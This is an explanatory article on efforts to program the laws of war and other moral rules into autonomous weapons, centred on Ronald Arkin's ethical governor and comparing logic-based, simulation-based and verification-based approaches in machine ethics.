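# Programming Ethics into Autonomous Weapons: Does It Solve the Moral Problems It Targets?

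## What does it mean to put ethics into a weapon's software?

Programming ethics into autonomous weapons means writing the laws of war, and sometimes other moral rules, into the software of armed robots so that the robots follow them. Researchers have worked on this since the mid-2000s. It is a branch of machine ethics, which tries to build machines whose behaviour follows moral rules, values or reasoning. Its best-known product is a software module called the ethical governor, developed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The module checks each proposed lethal action against stored rules and blocks those that break them.

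Arkin wanted to confine robots to the same laws of war and military orders that bind human soldiers, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. He called the work "very preliminary" but also "the beginnings of an ethical robotic warfighter" in a summary that the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argued that the approach misleads people and fails to address the moral problems it targets.

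### Weapons that work within limits and weapons that judge

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and the weapon strikes when the readings match its "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

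Such a weapon can be as simple as a landmine, which qualifies because the victim's footstep sets it off. The rapid-fire guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles also qualify, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target and then dive on it. A drone that only steers itself to a target someone has already chosen falls outside the definition.

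Governments have spent years on the wording. The United Nations forum for the subject is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. The word "identify" worried some participants, who feared that it would narrow the definition, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported in January 2026. The chair's remedy was a clause under which a system still counts even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. That clause matters for programmed ethics, since it means a weapon does not stop being autonomous because people wrote the rules it runs on. (The conference that could have opened treaty negotiations ended in November 2026 without doing so, according to JURIST's *UN arms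 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that talks will continue until 2028.)

Except for landmines, most autonomous weapons in service operate within external limits set by people. According to the ICRC, they typically attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, while an operator watches and can call off the attack. Many cannot move from where the crew put them. A gun of this sort needs no information about civilians. Whether its use is lawful depends on the people who decided where and when to turn it on.

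Programmed ethics instead aims for software that would use facts about a particular attack, such as who is present, what is nearby and how important the target is, to compute whether that attack is permissible.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor gives terms for this difference. His weakest category, the ethical impact agent, is any machine whose operation has moral consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that sounds when an aircraft is near the ground.

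An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and can work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting *from* ethics, whereas a cash machine only acts according to it. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

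On this scale, a landmine is an ethical impact agent, and a ship's gun with a stop that prevents it from firing into its own deck is an implicit one. The ethical governor attempts to be an explicit agent, because it stores explicit rules and tests each proposed attack against them. How far it succeeds is less clear, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A program that looks up a list of forbidden targets is not very different from a cash machine enforcing a daily withdrawal limit, whereas one that weighed civilian deaths against military gain in an unforeseen situation would be much closer to what Moor meant by an explicit agent.

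Moor thought explicit agents were the right goal, because full agents were too ambitious and implicit ones not ambitious enough. He cited armed drones and "battle bots" operating near civilians as a reason not to delay the work. But he also distinguished whether a machine is competent to make a decision from whether people should let it. Someone might reasonably prefer to choose their own dinner even if a robot could choose it very well.

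Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejected the lower levels of the scale, arguing that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. If Wandmacher is right, a robot with a governor is a piece of equipment, and the only agents involved are the people who built, bought and deployed it. Moor's own view is fairly close on this point, since he proposed that people should treat an explicit agent that goes wrong as the cause of the harm and repair it, as they would a faulty brake.

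### Four ideas from the laws of war

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, consists of the treaties and customs that limit how armies may fight. Designers of ethical weapons have mostly tried to program this law into them, so its main terms come up often.

Distinction is the legal duty to attack only combatants and military objects. A bus carrying soldiers to the front is a lawful target, but it stops being one an hour later when it goes back to carrying schoolchildren. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a similar bus to explain why tanks and radars, which are military by nature, are safer targets for an autonomous weapon than objects that are military only temporarily. People change status even faster, since a soldier gains protection the moment he surrenders or his wounds leave him defenceless.

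Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Flattening an apartment block full of families to kill one sniper on the roof would almost certainly violate it. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, found that state practice makes the ban customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states. The rule permits some civilian deaths. In a report on an expert meeting about proportionality, the ICRC calls such harm lawful, "albeit regrettable", if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

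Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon, giving a warning where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. If destroying either of two bridges would delay the enemy equally well, the commander must choose the attack likely to endanger fewer civilians.

Military necessity is the principle that an army may do what it needs to defeat its enemy, so long as the law does not forbid it. For example, an army may blow up a railway to stop tanks from reaching the front, but not burn a farm out of spite. The aid organisation Diakonia notes that the balance between military necessity and the principle of humanity depends on the issue. Necessity allows a good deal of destruction during combat, while humanity dominates the rules on caring for the wounded. Necessity does not excuse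 breaking the other rules, because states already took it into account when they agreed on them.

### Law, orders, just war theory and morality

A designer could also program rules that are not law. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given operation. They change from mission to mission and are often stricter than the law. A UK government doctrine publication (2018) lists separate manuals for the law of armed conflict and national rules of engagement. Just war theory is a philosophical tradition about when going to war is justified and what fighters may do in war. It has no legal force, and an act can be legal but wrong by its standards. Morality is wider than any of these and includes whatever else a person has reason to do or refuse to do.

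Suppose a marksman is aiming at an enemy soldier who is washing in a river with his rifle out of reach. The laws of war permit the shot because the soldier is a combatant who has neither surrendered nor been wounded. The rules of engagement may forbid it because commanders have agreed to a local truce. Traditional just war theorists hold that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, while others hold that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have little or no right to kill anyone. The marksman may also be unable to bring himself to shoot a naked man, even if everyone else tells him he may. A weapon in his place either fires or holds fire, so its designer has to decide which of these considerations to include in the program and which prevails when they conflict. Matthias criticized Arkin's concept for confusing these kinds of rule.

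### Five problems

The debate over programming ethics into weapons concerns five moral problems. Supporters say it would remedy some of them, while critics object that it fails to address others.

- Soldiers under stress commit crimes, out of fear, exhaustion or a wish to avenge dead friends. Arkin's hope is that a robot has no such feelings, and no life of its own to protect by shooting first.
- Weapons may attack unlawfully, because the software takes a civilian for a fighter or misjudges how much harm a strike will do.
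- Nobody may be fairly to blame when a machine kills wrongly. Philosophers call this situation a responsibility gap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) presents one proposed answer, meaningful human control: the requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon to answer for its attacks.
- Killing by machine may show disrespect for the people who die, including enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill. In a 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) lists the delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines as an ethical dilemma, separate from the difficulty of obeying the law.
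- The public may have no say over the rules. Matthias warned that experiments with "moral" robot controllers threaten to regulate battlefield ethics ad hoc, away from public scrutiny and democratic control.

An observer could in principle count crimes and unlawful strikes, so evidence can show whether software makes them rarer. It is harder to test whether software solves the other problems on the list. Even if a weapon never hit the wrong person, it could still leave nobody answerable for its killings or run on rules that no legislature had seen.

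### Solved or relocated

A moral problem counts as solved if the software settles the moral question, and as relocated if a person must still settle that question earlier, elsewhere or in another form.

The difference depends on how open the question was to begin with. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that a problem belongs to the ethics of AI only if we do not readily know what is right. Everyone already knows that shooting prisoners in revenge is wrong, and the difficulty is getting angry people not to do it. A machine that reliably recognised prisoners and held its fire would remove that difficulty and leave no moral question to answer. Much of what a weapon's software has to handle is less settled.

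Take a weapon that hunts military trucks on a road that civilians also use. The software gives each vehicle a score *p*, the probability that it is a military truck, and the weapon fires if *p* is above some threshold. If the scores are accurate, then out of every 100 vehicles that score 0.95, about five are civilian. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a little arithmetic shows what the choice involves. Let *M* be the value of destroying a military truck and *C* the badness of destroying a civilian one, measured on the same scale, with holding fire counted as zero. Firing does more good than harm on average when

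*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *M*.

A threshold of 0.95 therefore implies that hitting a civilian truck is 19 times as bad as destroying a military one is good. At 0.80 the ratio is 4, and at 0.99 it is 99.

Better engineering cannot show which of these ratios is right. Better sensors would push more vehicles' scores towards 0 or 1, so fewer would fall near the line, but someone would still have to decide where to draw it. The law does not supply a figure. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. The ICRC holds that such assessments cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile. Adopting the formula means taking a moral position even before choosing any number, because the formula allows a valuable enough target to justify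 any risk to civilians, which many moral philosophers would reject.

By the test, then, the threshold relocates the question of how much risk civilians should bear from a gunner beside the road to whoever sets the number. This can be an improvement, because a panel of officers and lawyers with weeks to think may well choose better than a frightened gunner with two seconds, and the weapon will apply their choice the same way every time. But the panel cannot see the road. The officer who later activates the weapon is closer to the scene, and on the ICRC's reading of the law, that officer must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

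## How does the ethical governor decide whether a weapon may fire?

The ethical governor is a late check on attacks that another part of the robot's software proposes. Arkin's team named it after the device that James Watt added to the steam engine to keep it running within safe limits. The governor has a certainty threshold like the one in the truck example and several other values, all of which people must choose before a mission.

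Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier defence grants, according to Communications of the ACM. His team spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and members of the public. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin wrote that 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. But 56% found it unacceptable for such a robot to take human life at all. The typical respondent was a young Western man who liked robots, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

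### From a proposed attack to a permitted one

The robot's software has a planning layer, which works out how to carry out the mission, and a faster reactive layer, which turns sensor readings into commands to move, aim or fire. The governor is a "bolt-on component" between this software and the hardware that executes the commands.

Its formal requirement is short. Let *U* be the set of all unethical lethal responses. Then for every response ρ that the robot carries out,

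ρ ∉ *U*.

If the reactive layer proposes an attack that belongs to *U*, the governor replaces it with the null response, meaning that the robot does not fire. The formula states a goal but gives no way to tell which attacks belong to *U*. For that the governor relies on stored rules, called constraints, and on evidence about the target. A proposed attack goes through five components:

1. The evidence generator combines the proposed action with sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence, and turns them into short logical statements, such as "Target Within Killzone" or "Target Is a Muster" (a gathering of soldiers).
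2. The evidence blackboard holds these statements for the other components to read. The generator produces them afresh each time the governor receives a proposed action.
3. The constraint interpreter fetches the active constraints from memory and tests them against the statements.
4. The collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm to civilians.
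5. The lethality permitter is the gate to the weapon. If it receives a message to suppress the attack, the robot simply resumes its mission.

After blocking an attack, the governor also reports which constraint was responsible, so that the planning layer or a human commander can try something else.

### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is either a prohibition on firing or an obligation to fire. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a rule protecting cultural property:

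| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions are for human readers. The interpreter evaluates the logical form, which in this case is true when the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The prohibition then applies, and the robot may not fire.

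The description protects the building, but the logical formula protects any target near it, so someone has to decide what counts as near. This change makes the weapon more cautious, but it shows that whoever translates a legal rule into code also makes choices about what the rule covers.

The robot keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in long-term memory from one mission to the next, and two people must give permission to change them. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory. These rules can include prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a designated "kill zone", and they are the only source of obligations.

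### The firing algorithm

The algorithm runs only while someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility for the mission. It first checks the target's identity. The robot's perception software assigns each potential target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire, but it can try to raise λ, for instance by moving to get a better view.

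If the target passes, the interpreter checks the prohibitions, and any true one blocks the attack. If the attack is blocked because an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces so they can take him prisoner.

Next, the interpreter checks the obligations, at least one of which must be true before the robot can fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate, and that specifying in advance which targets the robot must attack helps establish who is responsible for the killing.

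This makes holding fire the default, which is a safeguard. But it also removes the discretion of the marksman who cannot bring himself to shoot a soldier washing in a river. If the mission's rules require the robot to attack enemy soldiers, and nothing prohibits attacking them while they bathe, the governor has no basis for blocking the shot.

### Choosing a weapon and a release point

An attack that passes these tests still has to be proportionate. Arkin's team based this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's "principle of double intention", which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce the number of civilians who die, as well as not meaning to kill them.

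The collateral damage estimator begins with the most effective weapon for the target and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy it. It discards any point that would violate a prohibition. For each remaining point, it estimates the casualties and damage to buildings, which the team called "carnage", and it keeps the point with the least. If that point would cause too much harm given the importance of the target, the estimator tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

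A table determines how much harm is too much. The team scored each target's importance from 1 to 5 and called it "military necessity", although in legal terms the score corresponds to the expected military advantage. In an interview published as *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), Arkin told the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng that a person assigns the score.

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
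|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The team described these values as purely hypothetical, but any working version would need a similar table, and that table would contain most of the moral judgement about proportionality. In this one, a level 5 target justifies even high civilian harm, and nothing changes between levels 3 and 4. Because the software only looks up the answer, it relocates the moral problem rather than solving it. The person who fills in the table and the person who scores the target now decide how many civilians a target is worth.

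### The convoy and the cemetery

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone that hunts enemy forces along a fixed route. In one scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital is just west of the convoy, a crowded apartment block is to the north, and a stationary taxi is to the south.

The convoy has a necessity score of 2, so the table allows at most low collateral damage. None of the prohibitions applies to the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true. The estimator therefore searches for a way to attack.

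The team gave each weapon an invented chance of destroying a convoy of two to four vehicles: 2% for a chain gun (an automatic cannon), 20% for a Hellfire missile and 90% for a GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb. They set the distance from the impact point within which each weapon would harm civilians at 1 foot for the gun, 20 feet for the missile and 2,000 feet for the bomb. The bomb would damage buildings only within 500 feet, so on these figures it could leave a building standing and still kill people in the street outside.

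When the estimator evaluates the bomb, it rejects release points that would damage the hospital because a prohibition protects hospitals. It also rejects points that would damage the apartment block because the harm would exceed the table's limit for level 2. At level 5, the hospital would still be protected, but the apartment block could lose its protection if no less harmful release point existed.

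Eventually the estimator finds a release point that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack. The blast may kill the people in the taxi. Their deaths would count as low collateral damage, which is acceptable for this target.

A smaller weapon might have spared the people in the taxi. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles as well as two of the bombs. If each missile has an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four gives a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, compared with 90% for one bomb. Some commanders would accept the lower odds to save them. The algorithm cannot make this comparison, because it moves to a less effective weapon only if the more effective one fails. It minimises harm among the release points for one weapon but not across all the weapons on board, which falls short of Walzer's principle.

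In the cemetery scenario, the drone identifies a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone, and the reactive layer proposes to attack them. The evidence generator reports that the target is near a cultural landmark, so the cultural-property prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack without estimating the harm to anyone. Arkin's team based the scenario loosely on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral.

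So the governor blocks an attack on armed fighters among graves but permits one that may kill civilians in a taxi. That is not necessarily a mistake, since the laws of war also combine firm prohibitions with rules that allow some civilian deaths. But the outcome depends heavily on how the programmers classify things. The cultural-property rule mentions buildings and historic monuments, and the team decided to count a cemetery as a cultural landmark. If they hadn't, the attack on the fighters would have gone on to the next test.

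### What the team demonstrated

Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the governor is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. It was a working program, and the two scenarios show that it could apply rules to facts and reach the result its designers intended.

The demonstration ran entirely in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulator. The team set the reactive layer to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to block. As Dennis and Fisher point out, the case studies assumed that the robot could tell targets apart accurately and gave it the relevant information in advance. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that machines could not yet distinguish targets this well in most situations, though they believed machines would eventually do it better than people.

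The demonstration is therefore evidence only about the governor's logic. If the generator mistakenly identifies a wedding party as a muster of soldiers, the interpreter will apply that logic correctly to a false premise. The scenarios also didn't include a human soldier for comparison or measure how often the governor would go wrong.

### Guilt as a number

The governor is one of four parts of Arkin's ethical architecture. The part closest to it, ethical behavioural control, would put constraints inside the reactive layer to make the robot less likely to propose an unlawful attack. Arkin's final report recommends this design, but its listed stages of work only describe implementing the governor and the other two parts.

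The ethical adaptor deals with attacks that turn out badly. Arkin observes in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that guilt can lead to constructive change in people, and the adaptor imitates this effect with a single number. The number rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted or when operators criticise the robot's performance, and it cannot fall during a mission. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot does not feel anything.

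They adapted the formula from a psychological model that estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation:

guilt = *a* × (β − θ).

Here θ is a threshold that people set for each robot at the start of the mission, and β measures how bad the outcome was. The factor *a* is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The adaptor calculates β as a weighted sum of four kinds of harm. Friendly casualties have infinite weight, so one is enough to disarm the robot. Each civilian casualty has a weight of 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed have a weight of 50, and excess damage to civilian buildings has a weight of 25.

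In the team's example, a robotic helicopter on a mission of medium importance bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor treats each kind of harm as exceeding the prediction by one step, and leaves θ out of the sum:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

This is enough to disable the bombs, since the most destructive weapons have the lowest guilt thresholds. The helicopter continues attacking with its Hellfire missiles and again harms more civilians than predicted, which raises its guilt level to the maximum of 100. The adaptor then switches off all the helicopter's weapons. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed what happened or an operator overrides the adaptor.

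Of the 57.75 points, the two deaths account for only 1.5, and the rest comes from the excess over the predicted harm. The score therefore reflects bad prediction more than harm done. If the governor had predicted the deaths in the taxi, they would have triggered the adaptor only if someone complained. Importance also counts twice, because a high-priority target permits more civilian harm before the strike and a high-priority mission produces less guilt after it. The same strike would score 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance.

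Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and did not recommend them for real missions. They defended the design by arguing that it can only make the robot less destructive, which they considered better than having no such mechanism. That seems right, since a robot that consistently underestimates damage would at least stop eventually, although in the example it stops only after two bad strikes. The team also planned for the robot to use the review to work out new prohibitions, but had not implemented this.

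### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor is the part of the system that operators deal with directly. Before a mission, it takes them through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, military ID number and date of last training, which the software checks against a database.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The software presents the mission's obligations to fire one by one, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each of them.
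4. It then presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator must accept these too.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

The advisor also handles overrides. An operator who thinks the robot is about to make a mistake can withdraw its permission to fire immediately, without giving a reason. It is harder to make the robot fire when the governor has blocked it. The software shows the operator each prohibition that the attack would violate, with an explanation, and the operator must check them off individually. Two people must authorise the override, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system then sends a message to military lawyers and to international authorities, in the hope that this will make people consider the decision more carefully.

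An override reverses whatever the governor has decided, so commanders can set aside prohibitions that are absolute for the robot. Arkin and colleagues based this on Walzer's view that leaders may have to break the laws of war when catastrophe is imminent, and must bear the guilt if they do. But they thought it might be wise to leave out this kind of override, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

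The team had built only part of the advisor when they tested it. An experimenter played a naive user and went through two missions, one based on the Taliban funeral and the other on video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and were then told to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions both times. But an operator could click "next" through twenty screens without reading them, and the test did not measure whether the warnings would change anyone's behaviour. The team said that experiments on this were still under way.

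### What became of the project

In his final report, dated September 2009, Arkin said all the project's goals were complete, and the work ended around 2010. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in a project like this "get little or no feedback", and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use it. The department kept talking to him, which he took as a possible sign of interest.

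He later said that he had never intended the system for the field. In the interview with Weng, he called it a proof of concept and only one way of approaching the problem. He said that it was impossible to capture all the laws of war, and that such robots belonged in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and in high-intensity wars between states. He excluded modern counterinsurgency, which would rule out the kind of conflict behind the cemetery scenario, where his governor had performed as intended. The team had also kept machine learning out of the military design because the researchers feared that a robot in the field would start to generalise about whom it could attack.

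Arkin's group also adapted the governor for health care. People with early Parkinson's disease can lose facial expression, which may strain their relationship with their caregivers. The group put the governor in a small humanoid robot that steps in when, for example, the patient and caregiver start shouting at each other. Its rules come from occupational therapy manuals instead of the laws of war. In a 2017 paper for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Arkin cited this as evidence that the approach could enforce legal or social norms in many settings. He wrote that the governor's possible use in battle was "a decade or two away".

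The original project was presented as a way to give robots an artificial "conscience." Arkin described the governor more plainly for the UN, as a prototype that checked for prohibitions and made sure a commander's obligation was in place before an attack. In later work, he has stressed the aim of reducing harm to civilians. He does not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical in battle, but he argued against an outright ban on autonomous weapons because he thought they might eventually kill fewer civilians and destroy less property than human soldiers do.

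## What other ways of programming ethics have been tried?

Researchers have tried to build moral rules into machines with logical proofs, simulations, ranked lists of concerns and learning from examples. Most of them had hospitals, cars or civilian aircraft in mind, and little of their work has left the laboratory. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two groups that had put even limited moral principles into physical robots. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) still found no ethical robots in real-world use. Engineers could in principle adapt these techniques to weapons, but each would need things its inventors did not have to supply.

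### Proving that an action is permissible

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that a robot should act only if software can prove that the action is permissible. The proof uses a deontic logic, a formal system that has symbols for "ought" as well as for "not", "and" and "if". People choose an ethical code, translate it into the logic, and add general truths about time and action, along with facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem-proving program then searches for a proof. If the program cannot determine whether the action is permissible, the robot stops and waits for people to decide.

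Their example has two robots working overnight in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. One candidate code, a harsh form of utilitarianism, requires R1 to switch off the life support. Another, called O\*, forbids this and also forbids R2 to hold back the drug. If *term* stands for ending the life support, R1's duty under O\* follows in two lines:

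1. O\* → Ought(R1, not *term*)
2. O\*, therefore Ought(R1, not *term*)

The first line means that if O\* is in force, R1 ought to see to it that the life support stays on. The second adds that O\* is in force, so R1 has that obligation. Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that the robots always meet their strictest obligations, and used the software to check which of four codes guaranteed the best outcome. Only O\* did. But they had marked that outcome as the best themselves, so the software found the code that produces an outcome people had already chosen.

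A proof has one great advantage over a test, because it covers every situation that fits its premises and not just the ones somebody tried. Its weakness is that ordinary deontic logic breaks down when someone has already done wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated this with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about a surgeon. A version set in war has four statements:

- The army ought not to shell the village.
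- It ought to be that if the army does not shell the village, it does not tell the villagers to flee.
- If the army does shell the village, it ought to tell them to flee.
- The army shells the village.

The first two statements imply that the army ought not to warn the villagers, and the last two imply that it ought to. These conclusions contradict each other in standard deontic logic, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that every attack is permissible. This problem would arise often for a weapon, since much of the law of war governs situations that should never have arisen. Bringsjord and colleagues knew of logics that avoid the problem and were trying to adapt them.

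They also mentioned robots in warfare, whose code would have to forbid harm to noncombatants "save perhaps for certain very special cases", which are hard to write out. They strongly advised against using robots in life-or-death situations where experts cannot state the governing principles in clear English. An Air Force laboratory helped pay for the paper, and Bello later oversaw a Navy-funded project on robots with morals, according to RPI's *Teaching robots right from wrong*.

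Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to reduce how much morality people have to write down by encoding a test instead of a list of duties. The test comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. A maxim pairs an action with a purpose. On Olson's reading, a maxim is permissible if the action would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

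Suppose Karli wants money to travel and plans to get it by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who wanted travel money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and Karli's would fail. If she wills both her plan and that everyone follow it, she wills that her promise both work and fail. The logic derives this contradiction and classifies the maxim as impermissible. Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone. The logic includes no rule against lying or killing.

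The proofs need facts about the world, such as that people stop believing promises once others break them. In a weapon, the choice of facts could decide whether an action is permitted. Take the maxim of killing prisoners to avoid guarding them. If everyone did this, soldiers would stop surrendering and there would be no prisoners to kill, so the maxim fails the test. But the program can only derive this if someone has entered the fact that soldiers stop surrendering when captors kill them. Without that fact, the program finds no contradiction and classes killing prisoners as permissible. Missing information can therefore lead Olson's logic to permit an action, whereas it stops a robot that must prove its action permissible.

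Someone must also describe the action properly. Olson concedes that the test might permit a murder if someone described it in the maxim as destroying "a collection of cells", and that describing actions properly probably still takes moral judgement.

### Simulating the consequences

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each action the robot could take and scores the danger to everyone involved. In their introductory example, a robot and a human are heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

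| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the decision rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, which prevents the fall.

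The team tested the idea on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck played the human. It drove straight at the hole, which it could not detect, but swerved to avoid other robots. The engine simulated about 30 possible actions twice a second, looking 10 seconds ahead. The ethical robot diverted the "human" from the hole in every run.

Then the team added a second "human", at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the robot had time to save at least one. But sometimes it set off towards one, recalculated half a second later, turned towards the other and reached neither. The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between them, partly because Winfield thought that ethicists,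 not engineers, should write such a rule.

Most of those 14 failures could probably have been prevented without an ethicist. A program that picked one "human" at random and stuck to its choice would have avoided the dithering. Ethics would matter if the two "humans" differed in some relevant way, for instance if one were a child or had pushed the other towards the hole.

Simulation suits a morality that judges actions by their results. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield remarks that results can be estimated, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. A weapon would need far better estimates than the e-pucks did, because people under fire hide, freeze or run back for a child. In the e-puck experiment, the team programmed the simulated world in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings, and the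 "humans" only drove forwards.

In the hole example, only the order of the scores matters, so changing the 4 to a 6 would not affect what the robot does. An autonomous weapon would also need the size of each score to be right, because judging an attack that kills civilians and shortens a battle depends on how large the harm and the gain are.

### Verifying the choice

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish what a program will do in every situation a model covers, whereas testing shows only what a robot did in the runs somebody watched. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied formal verification to an unmanned civilian aircraft whose normal plans had failed. A planner proposes new plans and labels each with the ethical concerns it might breach. People rank the concerns beforehand, and the program compares plans by their most serious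 breach first.

In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The program turns left, which risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and to the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right would risk damage to the aircraft and a collision with a member of staff (rank 3), and going straight on would risk hitting an aircraft with people aboard (rank 4).

The team then used model checking, in which software explores every state the program can reach. For a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on, they proved that the program breached a concern only if every other plan still available breached one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

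Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, did the same for a rebuilt version of the consequence engine. They fed it all 65,536 combinations of four possible outcomes for four actions. The engine never chose an action that would put a human in the hole unless every other action would too. They also placed it in a simple world of 25 squares with two humans, and proved that a human never fell in if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person. But one of the humans fell in about 72% of the time, because the robot's first move took it to a far corner, and by the time it could detect the danger, the hole was in the way.

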